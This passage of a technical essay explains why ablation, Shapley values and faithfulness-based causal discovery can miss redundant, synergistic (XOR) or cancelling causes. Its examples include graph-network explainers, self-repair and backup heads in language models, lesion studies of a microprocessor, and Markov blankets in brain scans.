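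The test shows that the ten edges are enough for the verdict. But the wallet was linked to a transaction that involved several other fraudulent wallets, so other edges might have been enough too. The method lists an edge only if removing it alone raises the loss, so if two edges were each sufficient, it might list neither. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the program ignores the order of events, and that hidden common causes may mislead anyone who reads the subgraph as an account of the fraud itself.

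### Two sufficient causes

The simplest case of redundancy has two parts, a and b, and an output y that is on if either part is on:

y = a OR b

Suppose a and b are both on, so y is 1. Let the loss be 0 if the output stays at 1 and 1 if it drops to 0. Removing a leaves y at 1 because b is still on, so a scores 0 − 0 = 0. By the same calculation, b also scores 0. Yet removing both turns the output off and raises the loss to 1. The two parts produce the entire output, but going by the scores, neither does anything. CXPlain's last step divides each score by the total, which here would give 0/0.

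Gem's deletion step produces a different error. If Gem deletes a first, the loss does not rise, so it leaves a out. Deleting b then raises the loss, so Gem keeps b and reports it as the sole cause. It would have reported a if it had deleted b first. Either answer passes the accuracy test, because each part alone is sufficient.

Lin and colleagues show that Gem and two rival methods belong to a family that gives each edge a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Such a sum cannot represent an OR. An OR outputs 0 with both parts off and 1 with only one part on, so each part's weight must be 1. The sum with both parts on is then 2, but an OR outputs 1. The mechanism therefore lies outside H, the set of explanations the method allows.

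Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with a standard example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment and shatter it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken. On the simplest counterfactual view, an event is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, so neither throw counts as a cause. David Lewis, who developed the counterfactual theory, accepted that this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. By his account, then, a part that scores zero may still be a cause.

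In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's can reach it. Mueller expects ablation to reveal the main cause, Suzy's throw, and miss the backup, Billy's. This is right only if the backup is imperfect. If Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle just as well, preventing Suzy's throw makes no difference to the outcome, so ablation would miss both throws.

Mueller argues that these puzzles arise even when effects are not all-or-nothing, as in neural networks, because researchers usually set a threshold and discard any part whose effect falls below it. Suppose either of two parts alone would bring an output to 0.9, and both together bring it to 1. Removing either one lowers the output by only 0.1, so a researcher with a threshold of 0.2 discards both.

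### Self-repair in language models

Research on language models suggests that such cases are common. Most of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to calculate a score, or logit, for each possible next word. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

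This design allows two measurements of a part's importance. Its direct effect is how much its own output directly raises the logit of the predicted word. Its ablation effect is how much removing the part lowers that logit once all later layers have responded. The ablation effect should normally be at least as large as the direct effect, because removal may also disrupt later parts that depend on the missing one.

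In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers of attention heads from a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers and prompts, later layers changed in ways that reduced the damage. Another attention layer often increased its contribution, and blocks of neurons that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the response was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Earlier researchers had suspected that such behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, but this model was trained without it.

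Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the gap between the expected and actual drop in the correct word's logit when a head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

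Some of the repair, possibly 30%, came from a routine step that rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, even if no other component takes over the head's job.

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers had traced this ability to a circuit that includes three "name-mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only about 11% (0.28 from 2.57). Eight backup heads compensate for much of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

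Mueller considers the argument that a fast method is acceptable even if it misses a few components. The objection is that the omissions may not be random. Some kinds of behaviour may have more backups than others, and a method that misses backups will then systematically hide those kinds. The results of McGrath and colleagues, who conclude that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation, give this some support. But they also point out that the repair is usually incomplete, so single ablations still provide some information.

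### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components thought to switch on as backups when the main one is removed are counterweights that oppose it all the time. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the head adds. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1.5. A researcher who expected a fall of 3 might wrongly conclude that another component had supplied the missing 1.5.

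With a counterweight, the ablation score of 1.5 correctly measures what the head contributes to the intact model's output. With a true backup, a low score understates what the removed part was contributing. A single removal cannot distinguish the two cases because it tests only one level of the main component's signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied that signal in steps, from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer. A backup should do nothing until the signal has weakened enough and then respond abruptly, while a counterweight's response should change linearly with the signal.

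They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 downstream components they examined, 68 changed reliably with the signal, and of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the name-mover circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

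This kind of opposition also appears when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added. But GPT-2, the family with the name-mover circuit, was one of the two exceptions.

Counterweights probably do not explain everything. Three of the ten name-mover heads did not follow the straight-line rule, and a test in another model suggests that backup heads also play a part. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one after another from a 410-million-parameter model. The opposition from heads that suppress copying fell towards zero, as the counterweight account predicts, but the net contribution of backup heads also grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected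 later heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backup heads do not simply react to the loss of that input.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have used ablation for much longer, in the form of lesions, but they rarely know the true mechanism well enough to check the results. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which ran the Atari video game system. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

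They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Researchers following the usual logic of lesion studies would call these Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. Only one game happened to need a particular operation while starting up. The lesion results were accurate about which games would start, but the division into games does not match how the chip works, and the results would probably not hold for a fourth game.

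The 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect may have had backups, but the tests covered only the start of three games, so many may have had nothing important to do. Redundancy is probably a greater problem in brains, where, as Jonas and Kording note, other regions can take over from damaged ones.

They also applied Granger causality to the average activity of different areas of the chip. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results, and that the decoders influence the status bits. But it falsely detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The chip is deterministic, so it lacks the randomness that the method needs.

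Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running games. This would help researchers link lesions to functions, but removing one circuit at a time would still not reveal that two circuits could each perform the operation alone.

### Restoring parts as well as removing them

Redundancy is easier to find by starting with everything off. If a and b are both off, turning on either one switches y from 0 to 1, so both parts now score 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse how removal and restoration work for three ways of combining parts. With two parts, each worth 1, the output changes as follows:

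| Combination | Remove one part, other on | Restore one part, other off |
|---|---|---|
| a OR b | 0 | 1 |
| a AND b | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 |

Removal alone misses the OR and restoration alone misses the AND, but using both finds every part and shows how the parts combine, with little more than twice the compute. In a language model, restoration means running the model on an altered text and copying in one component's value from the original text. According to Chen and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits rely only on removal. If so, incomplete OR combinations would be common in published circuits.

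The proof covers combinations that feed directly into the output, and deeper ones can defeat both tests. Take

y = (a AND b) OR (c AND d)

with all four parts on. Removing any one part leaves the other pair intact, so nothing changes. Restoring any one part when all are off achieves nothing either, because each pair needs both members. All four parts score zero on both tests. Removing a and c together does turn the output off, so the analyst has to test pairs.

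### Removing groups

Gong and colleagues' method removes a known set of main components and then retests every other component. A component's score is the size of its effect after the removal minus the size of its effect before. In the OR example, a has no effect while b is present and a full effect once b is gone, so a scores 1. An irrelevant part scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on testing parts one at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant part, because the two can look identical there if the backup is perfectly dormant.

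In the name-mover circuit, this method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. So the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

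The method's main limitation is that the analyst must already know which components to remove first. Mueller notes that this makes preemption easier to uncover than overdetermination. With preemption, ablation may reveal the main component, and removing it may then expose the backup. But if two parts contribute equally and both score zero, the analyst has no obvious place to start.

Researchers can also remove a concept rather than a part. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing one unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words barely changed a model's predictions, because many units carry the same distinction. It recommends removing the corresponding direction in the model's activity, which deletes the information from all of them at once. This works only if the analyst has already identified the concept and its direction.

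Group tests can also expose an incomplete explanation. In the OR example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* finds that a alone, b alone, and the pair each reproduce the output perfectly, and that preferring smaller circuits leaves a tie between a and b. The tie disappears if the analyst damages the circuit and the full system in the same way and compares them. When a is removed, the circuit with only a stops working but the full system does not. Only the circuit with both parts responds like the full system.

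*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a different requirement, under which the output must survive the removal of any combination of the parts labelled unimportant. Its method tests randomly chosen combinations. The requirement correctly rules out the claim that neither a nor b matters, since removing both turns the output off. But it allows the claim that only a matters, because removing b has no effect while a remains.

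### Averaging over every combination

Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoid choosing a particular group. Imagine that the parts switch on in random order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in output at the moment it switches on:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [output with i and the earlier parts − output with the earlier parts alone]

In the OR example, a adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 1/2. The same holds for b. The two values add up to the full effect of 1, and neither part gets a value of 0.

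However, a AND b gives the same values, because a adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which again averages 1/2. Shapley values therefore do not distinguish the two mechanisms, even though losing one part stops the output under AND but not under OR. Having many backups also makes each value smaller. If any one of 20 parts is enough to produce the output, each gets 1/20, and a threshold of 0.1 would exclude them all.

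The greater difficulty is the number of runs required. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the parts, and n parts have 2ⁿ subsets. Testing 12 parts one at a time takes 13 runs, including one with nothing removed, while testing every subset takes 4,096. Testing every subset takes about a million runs for 20 parts and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

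Yavuz tested models on questions that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying the values of 12 chosen neurons from a question about the first step often made the models answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Because the group was small, Yavuz could then try all 4,096 subsets for each question in three models. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. A researcher who had found only one such subset might have presented it as the neurons responsible. The search covered only neurons that Yavuz had selected beforehand.

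For larger groups, researchers have to sample. They can estimate Shapley values from a limited number of random orders, though Schwab and Karlen list SHAP, a popular method of this kind, as slow. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) replaces the full list of combinations with a probability distribution over which parts to switch off, and uses it to study how parts act together. Sampling works well for effects that appear in many combinations, but it can easily miss an effect that depends on removing a few particular parts.

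*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that overdetermination poses no difficulty in principle, because researchers can run a model repeatedly on the same input and test a different part each time. But the number of runs soon becomes impractical as the groups of parts get larger. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which a computer can test. There are eleven main and backup name-movers in total, and the model has about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of eleven heads. Gong and colleagues did not have to search through these groups because earlier research had identified the three main heads.

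## Markov blankets and the faithfulness assumption

Because nobody can test every group of parts, many explainers begin by discarding the parts that look irrelevant. They often do this using a Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes a target independent of all the others. An explainer that finds the blanket can ignore everything else and still predict the target as well as the data allow. Most methods look for the blanket by testing which variables are independent of each other. These methods assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection. This assumption fails if causes act only in combination or if their effects cancel out.

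### Blankets in a causal graph

In a causal graph, a variable's parents are its direct causes and its children are its direct effects. If the graph accounts for all the independences in the data, the Markov blanket of a target consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

The weather example shows why the children's other parents belong in the blanket. Suppose that every storm floods a certain road, and that a blocked drain also floods it on one day in ten, whatever the weather. Pressure is low today, so the chance of a storm is 60%. Someone who sees the road flooded should raise that estimate to 94%, because a storm is the most likely cause of the flood. If they then learn that the drain is blocked, they should return to 60%, since the road would have flooded anyway. The drain has no effect on storms, but it helps to predict them once the state of the road is known.

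The blanket of the storm therefore contains the pressure, the road and the drain. It leaves out the barometer, which does not cause storms. If the approaching front affects the storm only by lowering the pressure, the blanket leaves it out too, because the front adds no information about the storm once the pressure is known. Yet the front is a cause of the storm, since diverting it would have prevented the drop in pressure. A blanket is complete for prediction, but it differs from a list of causes because it can include effects and variables with no influence on the target, and it omits every cause that acts only through other recorded variables.

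Two assumptions connect a causal graph to data. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects, given its parents. A researcher can therefore work out from a graph which independences the data should show. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. If both assumptions hold, the true causal graph is a perfect map of the distribution, meaning that it implies exactly the independences found in that distribution.

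Faithfulness allows a search to delete links. The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if it finds that the pair is independent given some set of other variables, which may be empty. According to *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), traditional methods that score whole graphs typically rely on faithfulness too. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a graph that links every pair implies no independences and so is compatible with any data.

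### PGM-Explainer

In *PGM-Explainer*, Vu and Thai (2020) apply these ideas to programs whose input is a graph. They object that earlier explainers only add up fixed weights, which ignores how parts depend on one another. Their method instead returns a Bayesian network, a graph of arrows with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents. In one example, the network's estimate of the chance that the program gives a node its predicted label rises from 47% when nothing is known about the node's neighbours to 66% once the state of one neighbour is known.

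For a program that classifies a whole graph, the method has three steps:

1. It perturbs each node at random with probability p, replacing the node's features with the average over all nodes. It runs the program on the altered graph and records which nodes it perturbed and whether the prediction changed significantly. Vu and Thai repeated this between 400 and 4,000 times, depending on the problem.
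2. It tests each node separately for dependence on the target, which is the change in the prediction, and discards the nodes that show none.
3. It fits a Bayesian network to the remaining variables by looking for the highest value of

score = log-likelihood − ½ log(n) × (number of parameters)

where n is the number of samples. The log-likelihood measures fit and grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with log n. The penalty therefore acts as a prior in favour of simple networks, and enough data can overcome it.

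The second step is different, because a discarded node cannot return. Vu and Thai use it as a shortcut. To find the blanket exactly, they would have to test for dependence while holding groups of other variables fixed, and a group of m two-valued variables requires 2ᵐ separate tests. Their Theorem 2 shows that the shortcut is safe if the distribution has a perfect map in which the target has no children. Every member of the target's Markov blanket then depends on the target when tested alone, because the blanket contains only the target's parents, and in a perfect map every parent depends on its child. A companion theorem covers targets that may have children, for which the method also keeps every variable that depends on one already retained.

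Vu and Thai acknowledge that not every distribution has a perfect map, and they restrict their theory to those that do. Their experiments suggest that the method works well on many other interactions. They designed one artificial problem so that no single neighbour determines a node's role. PGM-Explainer identified the relevant nodes with 95% accuracy, compared with 74% for SHAP and 61% for GNNExplainer. But in that problem, each neighbour on its own still carries a little information about the answer, so testing the neighbours separately could detect their relevance.

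### Causes that act only together

Suppose a program's prediction changes if the explainer perturbs exactly one of two nodes, a and b, and stays the same if it perturbs both or neither. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). If the explainer perturbs each node independently with probability p = 0.5, all four combinations are equally common. The prediction then changes half the time whether or not the explainer perturbs a, because it changes with a perturbed only when b is left alone, and with a left alone only when b is perturbed.

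Perturbing a therefore makes no difference to how often the prediction changes, and neither does perturbing b, so the explainer discards both nodes and retains nothing. Yet the Markov blanket is {a, b}, because the two together determine the outcome. This is a case of pure synergy, and more samples would not help, because the dependence being tested for does not exist.

Theorem 2 does not apply to this case because the distribution has no perfect map. A graph with a link between any two of the three variables would imply that those two depend on each other, but every pair is independent. A graph with no links would imply that the prediction is independent of a and b taken together, but together they determine it.

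At other values of p, the dependence appears. The prediction changes with probability 1 − p if the explainer perturbs a, and with probability p if it doesn't. At p = 0.1, these probabilities are 90% and 10%, and the test finds both nodes easily. At p = 0.45, they are 55% and 45%, a correlation of about 0.1. With the 400 samples that Vu and Thai used for graph classification, a test at the usual 5% level would detect that correlation only about half the time.

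A low p only partly solves the problem. If the prediction changes whenever the explainer perturbs an odd number out of five nodes, each node alone makes a difference of (1 − 2p)⁴, which is 0.41 at p = 0.1 but only 0.03 at p = 0.3. A low p also produces few samples that perturb several nodes at once, which an analyst needs to discover backups. At p = 0.1, only about four samples in 400 perturb both members of any given pair.

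The redundant mechanism y = a OR b gives the opposite result. If both parts are normally on and perturbing a part turns it off, the output changes only when both are off. At p = 0.5, it changes in half of the samples where a is off and in none where a is on, so testing each part separately finds both. Removing one part at a time misses this mechanism but finds the XOR, because b stays in its normal state when a is removed.

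| Mechanism | Remove one part at a time | Perturb at random with p = 0.5, then test each part |
|---|---|---|
| Output changes only if both parts are off (a OR b) | Misses both parts | Finds both parts |
| Output changes if exactly one part is off (XOR) | Finds both parts | Misses both parts |

In graph classification, PGM-Explainer hardly needs faithfulness to determine the direction of influence, because it sets the perturbations itself and any influence must run from them to the prediction. The assumption mainly saves computing time. For a graph of 100 nodes, testing each node takes 100 tests, testing each pair takes 4,950, and testing each group of three takes 161,700. Most researchers have enough computing power to test every pair, which would reveal the XOR but still miss a function that only shows up when three nodes are tested together.

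### Transfer entropy and the same function

XOR is also a problem for transfer entropy, the version of Granger causality based on uncertainty. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) uses two examples to argue that transfer entropy does not measure the flow of information. The paper measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

In one example, X and Y are independent series of coin tosses, and each value of Z is the XOR of the previous values of X and Y. The transfer entropies from X to Z and from Y to Z are both zero, although X and Y together completely determine Z. Conditional transfer entropy, which also takes the past of the third series into account, gives one bit from X and one bit from Y. But each value of Z contains only one bit, so the two scores count the same bit twice.

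In the other example, each value of Y is the XOR of the previous values of X and Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is now one bit, as if X supplied all the information. But an analyst who started with the past of X and then added the past of Y would attribute the whole bit to the past of Y. The information comes only from the two together. James and colleagues conclude that a network of links between pairs of variables is the wrong way to represent such systems, and suggest a hypergraph, in which one link can join three or more variables.

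The criticism is stronger for the first example than for the second. In the second example, flipping a value of X does flip the next value of Y, so the positive score correctly indicates that X is a cause of Y. The error is in interpreting the score as an amount of information that travelled from X to Y. A later paper, *Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2026), divides flow into three kinds: intrinsic flow comes from X alone, shared flow could come from the past of either series, and synergistic flow requires both. Transfer entropy is the sum of the intrinsic and synergistic kinds. The paper's method separates them and correctly classifies the bit in this example as synergistic.

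How much this matters in practice depends on how common such functions are. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, calculated the score for every possible function of two binary inputs. Only XOR and its negation, XNOR, gave zero for inputs that affect the output. For OR, each input scores 0.31 bits, so both links are visible, although the total of 0.62 bits is less than the 0.81 bits in the output.

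Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then used simulated evolution to produce small artificial neural circuits, 98 that detected motion perfectly and 71 that located sounds perfectly. Transfer entropy between pairs of neurons found 70% of the true influences in the motion circuits and 81% in the sound circuits. It also reported more false links than correct ones, on average 15 versus 13 in each motion circuit and 34 versus 22 in each sound circuit. They attribute the missed links to functions that, like XOR, hide information. They had noise-free recordings of every neuron, so the measure would probably do worse on a real brain. But artificial circuits cannot show how often real neurons compute functions like XOR.

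Some mechanisms look alike even when an analyst considers all the variables together. *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (James and Crutchfield, 2016) constructs two distributions over three variables. The rules behind the first each involve only two variables, while the rules behind the second, one of them an XOR, each involve all three. All the standard information measures, conditional or not, have the same values for both distributions, so no score built from them can tell the two mechanisms apart. Ten standard programs for learning Bayesian networks returned three unconnected variables in both cases, although any two of the variables share one bit. James and Crutchfield say this is because a graph without loops cannot represent either structure. That explanation seems incomplete, because a graph linking all three variables would not contradict any independence in the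 data. The programs' default settings may also have contributed.

### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness can also fail in a system where every relationship is a straight line. Suppose that x affects y both directly and through z:

z = 2x + e₁

y = 3z − 6x + e₂

Here x, e₁ and e₂ are independent random numbers with variance 1. Raising x by 1 raises z by 2, which raises y by 6, but the direct effect of x lowers y by 6. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = 3e₁ + e₂, which does not contain x. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the general rule that x and y become independent whenever the direct effect is exactly minus the product of the effects along the other path.

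The PC algorithm finds that x and y are uncorrelated and deletes the link between them. It then has to decide on the directions of the two remaining links, x to z and z to y. If z passed the influence of x on to y, or caused both, x and y would be correlated. The algorithm therefore concludes that z is a common effect:

x → z ← y

This graph omits one real link and reverses another, so a researcher who trusted it would expect a change in y to alter z. It is still a perfect map, because it implies exactly the one independence found in the data. Observing the same three variables for longer would therefore not expose the mistake. This system differs from XOR at p = 0.5, which has no perfect map.

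*When Dependence Disappears* retells a medical example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills directly increase the risk of thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself increases the risk. If the two effects were equally large, data on pills and thrombosis would show no connection, even though the pills would be harming some women and protecting others.

Even an approximate cancellation can make the search delete a real link. If the direct effect in the numerical example is −5.5 instead of −6, raising x by 1 raises y by 0.5 overall. The variance of y is then 0.25 + 9 + 1 = 10.25, and the correlation between x and y is 0.5/√10.25, or about 0.16. With 100 samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant at the 5% level, so the search will delete the direct link about two times in three, even though it is the largest effect in the system. The search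 would need roughly 320 samples for an 80% chance of keeping the link.

The faithfulness assumption matters when the order of events is unknown. If a researcher knows that x comes before z and z before y, an ordinary regression of y on both x and z recovers the direct effect of x on y. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) point out in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that faithfulness is then unnecessary, because the only remaining task is to estimate the strength of each possible arrow.

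### How often effects cancel

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. In the example, the effects cancel only if the direct effect is exactly −6. If the strength of each arrow is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting that value is zero. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved a general version of this for linear systems.

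The proof covers only exact cancellation, but with limited data, near-cancellation causes the same problem. Uhler and colleagues therefore asked how often at least one correlation that should be visible is smaller than some threshold λ, either in the raw data or after controlling for other variables. They generated random linear systems with arrow strengths between −1 and 1. The table gives their results for ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, and the approximate number of samples needed for a correlation of size λ to be significant.

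| λ | Systems with at least one correlation below λ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | 400 |
| 0.01 | About 90% | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | About 70% | 4 million |

Some of these failures involve weak arrows and no cancellation. If only one path joins each pair of variables, nothing can cancel, so a correlation is small only if an arrow on the path is weak. For ten variables arranged this way, Uhler and colleagues prove that the failure rate is at least 1 − (1 − λ)⁹, or about 9% at λ = 0.01. If one variable instead influences another through eight separate intermediates, the lower bound at the same λ is over 99.99%. Requiring every arrow to have a minimum strength reduced the failures in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, where effects can cancel along many paths.

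These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because a search may never run the test that would mislead it. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which two linked variables become independent only when the analyst controls for both one of their shared effects and another variable. The algorithm has already identified the shared effect as downstream, so it never runs that test and recovers the correct graph despite the violation. However, failures were only slightly less common when Uhler and colleagues restricted their count to tests on linked variables with a limited number of controls.

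The other objection is that causal strengths in nature are not set at random. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares systems whose causal effects cancel out to rational numbers. A point chosen at random on the number line has probability zero of being rational, but people often encounter rational numbers because they don't choose numbers at random. Similarly, biologists study organisms that have survived, and many survived because some of their internal processes balance each other.

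Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water varies greatly. Two pumps in their muscle cells together keep the balance of ions steady, and in extreme conditions the slugs also seal themselves off from the water. External saltiness affects the cells in several ways, yet over the slugs' natural range the saltiness inside is independent of the saltiness outside, so small natural variations would not reveal the connection. Biologists know to look for it only because they already know that salt matters to slugs.

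Infrequent measurement can produce the same appearance in a system that is only briefly out of balance. If a process returns to equilibrium within 50 milliseconds and an instrument takes a reading every 500 milliseconds, the readings will miss the response. Andersen gives good reasons to expect cancellation in regulated systems, but does not estimate how many links it would hide in a typical organism.

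*When Dependence Disappears* describes another way a dependence can be hidden, without two paths balancing. In its simplified ecosystem, having more predators reduces prey growth during one phase and increases it during another. If the phases are equally long, the effects average out and the pooled data show almost no connection. This is another form of XOR, since growth is high when predators are few in the first phase or many in the second. An analyst can find the connection by testing predator numbers and phase together, but only if the phase was recorded.

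*When Dependence Disappears* argues that such near-independence arises naturally in systems with feedback and cycles, without any fine-tuning. However, its example requires the phases to be about equally long. In the simplest version, predators and growth each take two values, and the phase alone determines which values occur together. If the phases occupy 55% and 45% of the time, the correlation is 0.1. A test might easily miss this with a few hundred samples, but not with a few thousand.

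### Weaker assumptions

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, consider cancellation "very likely" in practice because biological and engineered systems often contain stabilising pathways. They propose using experiments to find links, whereas the usual approach uses them only to determine the links' directions. Their version of faithfulness requires a visible response only in effects that a variable reaches by a single path.

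In the numerical example, z is the only such effect of x. Forcing x to a new value changes z but leaves y the same on average. If the researcher holds z fixed and changes x, y falls by 6 for each unit increase in x, which reveals the direct link. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that experiments like these can identify the whole graph if there are no hidden common causes or loops. The number of experiments grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, and some require fixing several variables at once. The team tested the approach on synthetic data because large real data sets of this kind do not exist.

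Fixing variables one at a time would still miss an XOR with equally likely inputs. If we fix a to on and leave b as a fair coin toss, the output is also a fair coin toss. The effect of a is visible only when b is fixed too.

*Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (Hourican and Quax, 2026) addresses this problem using only observational data. Its weaker condition allows a link to stay if it has support from either an ordinary dependence or a suitable dependence among three variables. In the main test, Z is the XOR of X and Y with 5% of its values flipped, and W is a copy of Z with 10% of its values flipped. The test shows that synergy can violate faithfulness even in a noisy system.

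A search can lose the links from X and Y to Z when it trims the list of candidates for Z's blanket, or later when it prunes the assembled graph. Hourican and Quax changed the trimming stage so that a variable could stay if controlling for one more variable restored its dependence on Z. They also protected links from pruning if two variables together supplied at least 0.3 bits more information about a target than the sum of what each supplied alone. With 10,000 samples, neither change alone recovered both links in any of 20 data sets. Together they recovered both links in all 20, but also added false links.

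Recovering the links does not determine their direction. If Z is the XOR of X and Y, then X is also the XOR of Y and Z, so any of the three variables could be the common effect. Knowing that X and Y come before Z would rule out two of the three possible graphs. Hourican and Quax argue that a method without that knowledge should return all three, and they built a second method that does. When the signal was weaker, this method kept every rival graph in 48 of 50 data sets, while a method that first chose a single set of links never did.

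This second method is slow. None of its 400 searches with 12 or 20 variables finished before the researchers stopped them. On an ordinary chain of causes, where faithfulness holds, the standard PC algorithm did better. The weaker condition is therefore worth using mainly when a researcher has reason to suspect synergy.

Researchers have little guidance on which version to assume. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) says that the field has "no principled means to decide between identifiability assumptions other than mathematical beauty". It compares faithfulness with a less popular alternative based on covariances and finds them equally untestable, with neither better supported by theory. However, Andersen credits Zhang and Spirtes with splitting faithfulness into two parts and showing that data can reveal a violation if only one part fails, though she doubts that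 this would work for the sea slugs' pumps.

An algorithm may also succeed when its stated assumptions are false. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* cites FLOP, a method introduced for linear systems with normally distributed noise. Its performance hardly dropped when its inventors tested it with other kinds of noise, possibly because the covariance condition still held. To find out how much violation a method tolerates, researchers have to violate each assumption by increasing amounts. *TCD-Arena* (2026) does this for methods that analyse time series, making two paths cancel more and more closely. It does not yet include XOR, which its developers plan to add.

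## Markov blankets as boundaries in the brain

PGM-Explainer uses a Markov blanket only to shorten a list of variables. In the literature on the free energy principle, a Markov blanket is instead the boundary between a system and its surroundings. The principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that any system that stays distinct from its environment behaves as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. Free energy measures how badly the system's implicit model of the world accounts for those sensations, and the system acts to keep free energy low.

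On this view, the world divides into four groups of states. Internal states belong to the system and external states to its environment. The blanket between them consists of sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence. For a single neuron, *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* identifies the sensory states with the synapses that receive signals, and the active states with the axon and terminals that send them on. Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2021), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, apply the same division to brain regions and brain-wide networks.

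The blanket must also screen the inside from the outside:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

Air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm in the same sense, but nobody would call air pressure the boundary of a storm.

### Drawing blankets from a brain scan

Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) divided a human brain in this way in *Parcels and particles*. They used 360 scans of one person, taken 3.22 seconds apart, mostly while the person watched dots on a screen. They call each parcel a "particle".

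1. **Summarise the scans.** They grouped points lying within about 4 millimetres of each other and reduced each group to one signal, which gave 1,024 signals.
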